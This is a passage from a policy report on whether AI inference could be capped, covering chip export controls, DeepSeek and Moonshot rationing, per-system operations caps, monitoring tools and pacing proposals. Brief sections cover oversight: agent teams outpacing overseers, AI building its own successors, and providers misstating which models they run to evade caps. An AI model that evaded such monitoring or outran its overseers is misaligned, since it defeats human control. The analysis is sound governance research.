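| Electricity, counting only better chips | 1.4-fold | 3.4 months | 71% of the original |
| Chip-hours in H100-equivalents, counting only better hardware | 1.8-fold | 2 months | 57% |
| The same, if models also need half as much computing per task each year | 3.5-fold | 4 weeks | 28% |
| Spending on AI, at the recent fall in cost for the same performance | 13-fold | 2 weeks | 8% |

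The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. The second row is based on Epoch AI's figures for the growth of agent capacity (4.6-fold) and arithmetic power (2.6-fold). It is probably too low for a capped industry, because owners would use up their allowance on their newest chips and leave the old ones idle. The halving in the third row is only an assumption, but a modest one compared with the falls in cost that Epoch AI has measured.

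The resets would be harder to agree on than the original limit. With 4.6 times as much capacity for agent work after one year, owners who kept that work constant would be using only 22% of that capacity, despite having paid for all the chips. Even if the agreement let AI work double each year, more than half of the capacity would stand idle, and every reset would reopen the argument over whose share should shrink. Oil producers have long had such arguments over quotas, even though a barrel of oil stays the same size.

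Someone would also have to check the figures. A company could under-report its chip-hours, classify customers' work as something other than AI, or rent chips abroad under another name. Outsiders can estimate a large site's capacity from its power supply and cooling equipment, but not how much of the work inside is inference. So the participants would have to let inspectors into their data centres, which hold some of their most valuable secrets. If an inspector found a company cheating, the others could not sue, because courts don't enforce illegal agreements to restrict output.

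## Limits set by governments: chip export controls and proposed caps

Governments, unlike the companies, can set a limit by law, inspect data centres and punish violations. None has yet capped total AI use. The measures in force or under discussion have narrower targets, and most would still allow total use to grow.

| Measure | What it limits | Who enforces it | Would total use fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
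| US export controls | advanced chips sold to China | US Commerce Department | No. China's capacity grows more slowly, but other buyers take most of the chips |
| Country caps on chip imports (withdrawn in 2025) | chips a country could import over three years | US Commerce Department | No, though some countries' capacity would have grown more slowly |
| Cap on operations per second | the speed of each AI system | national regulators, under an international agreement | No, because owners could run more systems |
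| Data-centre moratorium | new buildings | local or national authorities | No, but the ceiling would rise more slowly |
| Power cut-off rule | electricity for large users in an emergency | grid operators | Only for some hours in one region |
| Pacing of frontier development | new models and their use in AI research | government agencies and the developers | Probably not, and it could rise |

### China's share of the world's AI chips

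US export controls on chips for China are the closest thing to a test of a cap imposed from outside. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of all advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The controls don't limit China's total computing capacity directly, but they make the best chips hard to get.

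Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies own only about 5%, a share that Epoch AI says has fallen over time, but this figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling brought China 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the roughly 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself gives nearly two million, or about a tenth of the world's 20 million.

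The gap is wider between single sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and drew 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly five times as much as Epoch's figures imply for OpenAI's Stargate sites, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. A small site hinders training a model more than serving one, since separate data centres can serve separate customers.

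Horinger also shows that China could still add computing capacity quickly under the controls. Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and its capacity more than quadrupled over the next 14 months. Epoch AI expects slower growth from now on, to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Nearly all of China's AI computing power arrived after the controls began. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips while they were still legal, equal to about 62,000 H100s. That is about 3% of what China had at the end of 2025. It isn't clear that the controls have slowed China's recent growth below the world's. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), 2.77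 times the figure a year before. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count. The two counts may not cover the same chips, so the small difference means little.

### What the H20 could do

The early controls restricted chips mainly by arithmetic speed, so a chip could comply and still be useful for inference. An H20 performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, but it moves data in and out of memory about 20% faster. Generating tokens depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the H20 is at least as good as the H100 for that part of inference.

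According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the April 2025 licence requirement. These roughly 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 220,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.75 million. This bandwidth advantage is smaller with long inputs, unless the provider reuses stored text. China's 10% share of computing power therefore probably understates its share of the world's capacity to answer ordinary questions.

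The April 2025 rule extended export controls to chips with the H20's memory bandwidth. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and for a time this limited Chinese capacity more than the US controls did.

### Rationing at DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and soon had more customers than it could serve. By 6 February it had stopped letting developers add money to their accounts, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* reports that developers could still spend their existing balances. The company also announced higher prices for its chat model from 8 February.

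This was stricter than OpenAI's closing of a subscription plan. A subscriber's allowance renews every month, but developers paying for DeepSeek's own service could use only the prepaid balances they already held. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. When it ended, a DeepSeek representative warned that capacity would remain tight during the day, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The suspension did not stop people from using R1 elsewhere, because its weights were public and cloud companies in China and the United States were already running it for their own customers.

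Moonshot AI had a similar shortage in July 2026, when demand for its Kimi K3 model nearly reached the company's capacity within 48 hours and it stopped taking new subscribers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the pause to the export controls and adds that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought it more likely that Moonshot had not foreseen how popular the model would be (ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, 2026). Su also called K3 very demanding to run, which is consistent with its size of 2.8 trillion parameters.

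OpenAI's experience supports Su, because the company faced no export controls and still closed its $200 plan two months later for the same reason. A pause after a popular launch is therefore weak evidence that the controls were limiting a company's computing capacity. A shortage that continues long after a launch is better evidence, because by then a company with money and unrestricted access to chips would have ordered more.

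DeepSeek seems to have had such a shortage in November 2026. Users of its free app complained of daily quotas, which some reached in less than two hours, and DeepSeek cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters. It also stopped supporting long conversations after a week without activity. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) notes that DeepSeek made no announcement and had no paid plan for the app, so users could not pay to use it more.

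DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 15 November, more than any other model. That equals 43% of all the traffic OpenRouter was routing in early September. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to choose between training models, serving paying developers and offering free chat. Free users are the obvious ones to ration, and the app's limits are weak evidence of DeepSeek's total output.

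### How far the controls held down use

China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to TechNode, a 1,400-fold increase. Xinhua still reported 140 trillion in August, another sign that the June figure of over 500 trillion comes from a different count. Even by the lower figure, export controls did not hold Chinese use at a fixed level.

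Additional chips alone can't explain that growth. If China's computing capacity had grown 2.8-fold a year throughout, it would have risen about tenfold, so tokens per unit of capacity would have risen 140-fold. Some of that increase must come from using chips that had been idle or training models, and some from counting the same stored text again at each step of an agent's work. Smaller and more efficient models account for an unknown part of the rest.

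People who argue that the controls failed usually cite the efficiency of DeepSeek's models. In testimony to Congress in 2025, the AI policy researcher Gregory Allen accepted part of this argument but denied that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for about two months, but that figure excludes hundreds of earlier experiments. The February 2025 shortage suggests that efficiency does not remove the need for chips in inference either. DeepSeek had some of the most efficient models in the world, but it ran out of capacity because their low prices and good answers attracted more users than its chips could serve.

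China's own chips have done less to fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI bases the 2028 figure on Nvidia having 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and getting nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

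Chips rented abroad could matter more than either. Under the current rules, a Chinese company may generally rent chips in another country, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is better read as a maximum than as an estimate, because it is close to all the capacity American cloud companies would have left after serving the leading US developers. Even the lower figure would equal a third of the computing power inside China. The Remote Access Security Act, proposed in the US Congress, would extend the controls to rented chips.

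The controls have probably still kept a good deal of capacity out of China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips, if the United States allowed their export in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the shipment would also have one and a half times the computing power China had at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies would have bought close to that many, the controls have deprived them of more than half of the capacity they could have had.

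Export controls on China hardly change the world's total computing capacity, because chipmakers have been selling all they can make and other buyers take most of the chips that China can't have. Google's limit on Meta worked the same way. The exceptions are chips made specially for China, such as the H20, for which Nvidia had few other customers. Chinese developers can also reach foreign users without supplying the chips, by publishing their models for others to run. Xinhua reports that by late July 2026 Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 13 weeks in a row.

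In China, as elsewhere, one company was short of chips while others had some to spare. The ministry put utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, a few weeks before Moonshot turned subscribers away. If that average also holds for AI chips, running them all day would have yielded 40% more output.

### Caps on each country's imports

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped how much advanced computing power most countries outside a small group of close allies could import between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, before companies had to comply.

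Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so a country could have imported roughly 50,000 H100s. Companies with a special licence could have exceeded the cap, and chips as weak as the H20 didn't count towards it.

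Whether the cap would have limited anyone depends on how people use AI. A country could have used its whole allowance on about 274 of Nvidia's GB200 racks. On Epoch AI's assumptions, those racks could produce about 94 million output tokens a second from short inputs. If all nine million residents of Switzerland, one of the capped countries, read AI text at once, they would need about 45 million tokens a second. The cap looks much tighter for agents, since the same racks could run about 800,000 of them on medium inputs, one for every 11 residents, or 67,000 on the longest inputs.

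Even then, the cap would have applied only to chips in Switzerland, and the Swiss could still have sent requests to data centres abroad. To limit people's use of AI, a national cap on chips would also have to cover foreign services.

### Caps on operations per second

The best-known proposal to limit inference by law is in Keep The Future Human, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It would ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train, or that runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Aguirre wants governments to put both caps into national law and an international agreement, and to enforce them with security features built into chips.

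The speed cap of 10²⁰ operations per second applies to each system separately. About 50,000 H100s can reach it using 8-bit operations. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, enough to run about 400 systems at the limit. A company with more chips could legally start another system, so total use could grow as fast as before.

Few systems come near the cap. By a rough estimate for Kimi K2.6, an agent needs about 2.3 quadrillion operations a second if it writes 35 tokens a second and reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, without reusing anything. That is slightly more than one H100 can do. About 44,000 such agents would fit under the cap even if a regulator counted them all as one system.

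The effect of Aguirre's cap depends heavily on what counts as one system, but neither a narrow nor a broad definition would limit total AI use. A narrow definition could reasonably treat thousands of agents that divide up a task and share their results as one system, and much of the cap's purpose is to stop such a system from outpacing its overseers. A broad definition would also group together thousands of strangers who use the same model, though they have little in common except the software. Under that definition, OpenAI's service of late 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at 480,000 H100-equivalents, would have been more than nine times over the limit. OpenAI could then have spread its customers over ten different models, or lost some of them to other companies.

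Lowering the cap on each system would still not limit total AI use. A cap of 10¹⁶ operations a second would rule out large teams of agents and probably slow some services, but people could still run as many small systems as they had chips for. To limit the total, a law would have to cap the combined computing rate of all systems and divide it among their owners, as a fishing quota divides a catch. Aguirre's proposal has a different aim and does not do this.

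### What regulators can measure and enforce

Existing laws don't cap inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the rules that use computing thresholds and finds that all of them concern training. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. A developer can partly avoid such thresholds by training a smaller model and using more computation on each answer. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra computation during use.

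Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. For 15 of them, a major provider already runs the underlying technology as part of its business. But the rating covers only whether the technology exists, and a tool built for billing may fall far short of what a regulator needs. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating, so the ratings are informed judgments, not measurements.

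The tools work much better against customers than against providers. Ansari finds them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. Users can get around a personal limit by spreading requests over many accounts, and providers can get around a model-specific cap by misstating which model they are running. None of the 20 tools is adequate against a state that runs the models itself. An international cap on total use would therefore be weakest against a signatory government that intended to break it.

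Cloud companies are the obvious choice to enforce a limit because they already keep records of their customers. For training, they would need to monitor only a few large customers with jobs lasting weeks. Inference involves vast numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, and checking each one would intrude on people's privacy. A cap on total computing would avoid part of this problem because the regulator would need to know only how much computing each data centre did. It would still miss models that people run on their own computers, which Ansari's ratings don't cover either.

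### Moratoria on new data centres

A moratorium on new data centres limits buildings, which are much easier to see than computation. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and that December Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium. Residents mostly object to higher power bills, water use and noise. Sanders also wants to give democracy time to catch up with AI, which is close to the argument from human pace.

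A moratorium on new construction leaves existing chips running, so it can't reduce total use. It also takes effect slowly, because builders normally finish what they have started. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the outer shell to full operation. If other builders took as long, a moratorium would barely affect the world's capacity in its first year.

Suppose, though, that the United States stopped every new AI data centre at once, including those under construction. If the world has 100 units of computing power and would normally have 260 a year later, 72% of the 160 new units, or about 115, would have gone to the United States. If all of those chips went unused, the world would have 145 units, and the ceiling on AI use would still rise by 45%. If owners installed half of them, either abroad or in place of older chips in existing buildings, the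 ceiling would roughly double.

Singapore's experience suggests that many data centres blocked by a national moratorium would be built abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began again, selectively, in 2022. Developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and served Singapore from there. A local ban has even less effect on total capacity, since a company can usually build in the next county. To hold back world capacity for long, a moratorium would have to cover most countries that have enough electricity.

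### Rules for cutting off power

Grid operators have more direct control. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, new users that draw 75 megawatts or more must have equipment that lets the operator disconnect them in an emergency. A site the size of Horinger would be well above that threshold. Few other legal powers can stop chips already running, and this one works within minutes.

Briefly cutting grid power to data centres hardly affects total AI use over a year. If a grid operator cut off every large data centre for 40 hours, the chips would lose less than 0.5% of the year's 8,760 hours. Companies could move urgent requests to another region and let AI agents finish their work afterwards. Many data centres also have backup generators, so losing grid power doesn't always stop the computing.

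A government could in principle use the same switches to limit AI use for months. The Texas law doesn't allow this because it covers only grid emergencies. A government that tried it would also have to decide what else to switch off, because a grid operator can see how many megawatts a site draws but not whether its computers are running AI agents, processing card payments or storing hospital records.

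### The calls to pace frontier development

Calls in 2026 to slow AI down have mostly concerned new models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. They worried that AI systems would increasingly build their own successors and that people would be unable to follow the process. Everyday use, such as asking Claude to draft a contract, doesn't obviously add to that risk.

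The most detailed proposal is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their offices, and the government could block a dangerous training run. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan does not limit how many people may use existing models or how many agents they may run.

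Anthropic also chose on its own to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities. Like OpenAI's delays, holding back a release may spare Anthropic a surge in demand for a while, but it doesn't limit use of older models.

A delay in training could even increase total use, because it frees chips. Customers receive a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's computing, so giving them another tenth of the total would let the company handle 40% to 50% more customer use. The company might instead give the chips to its safety researchers, whose agents also use tokens.

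In these plans, only the waiting periods before a new model may assist with research limit inference directly. They apply inside a few companies, to one model at a time. Researchers can keep using the previous model, much as OpenAI's researchers switched to other models when the company restricted work on Astra. That may be enough for Amodei's purpose, since the older model is less able to speed up development of the next one, even if it uses just as many chips.
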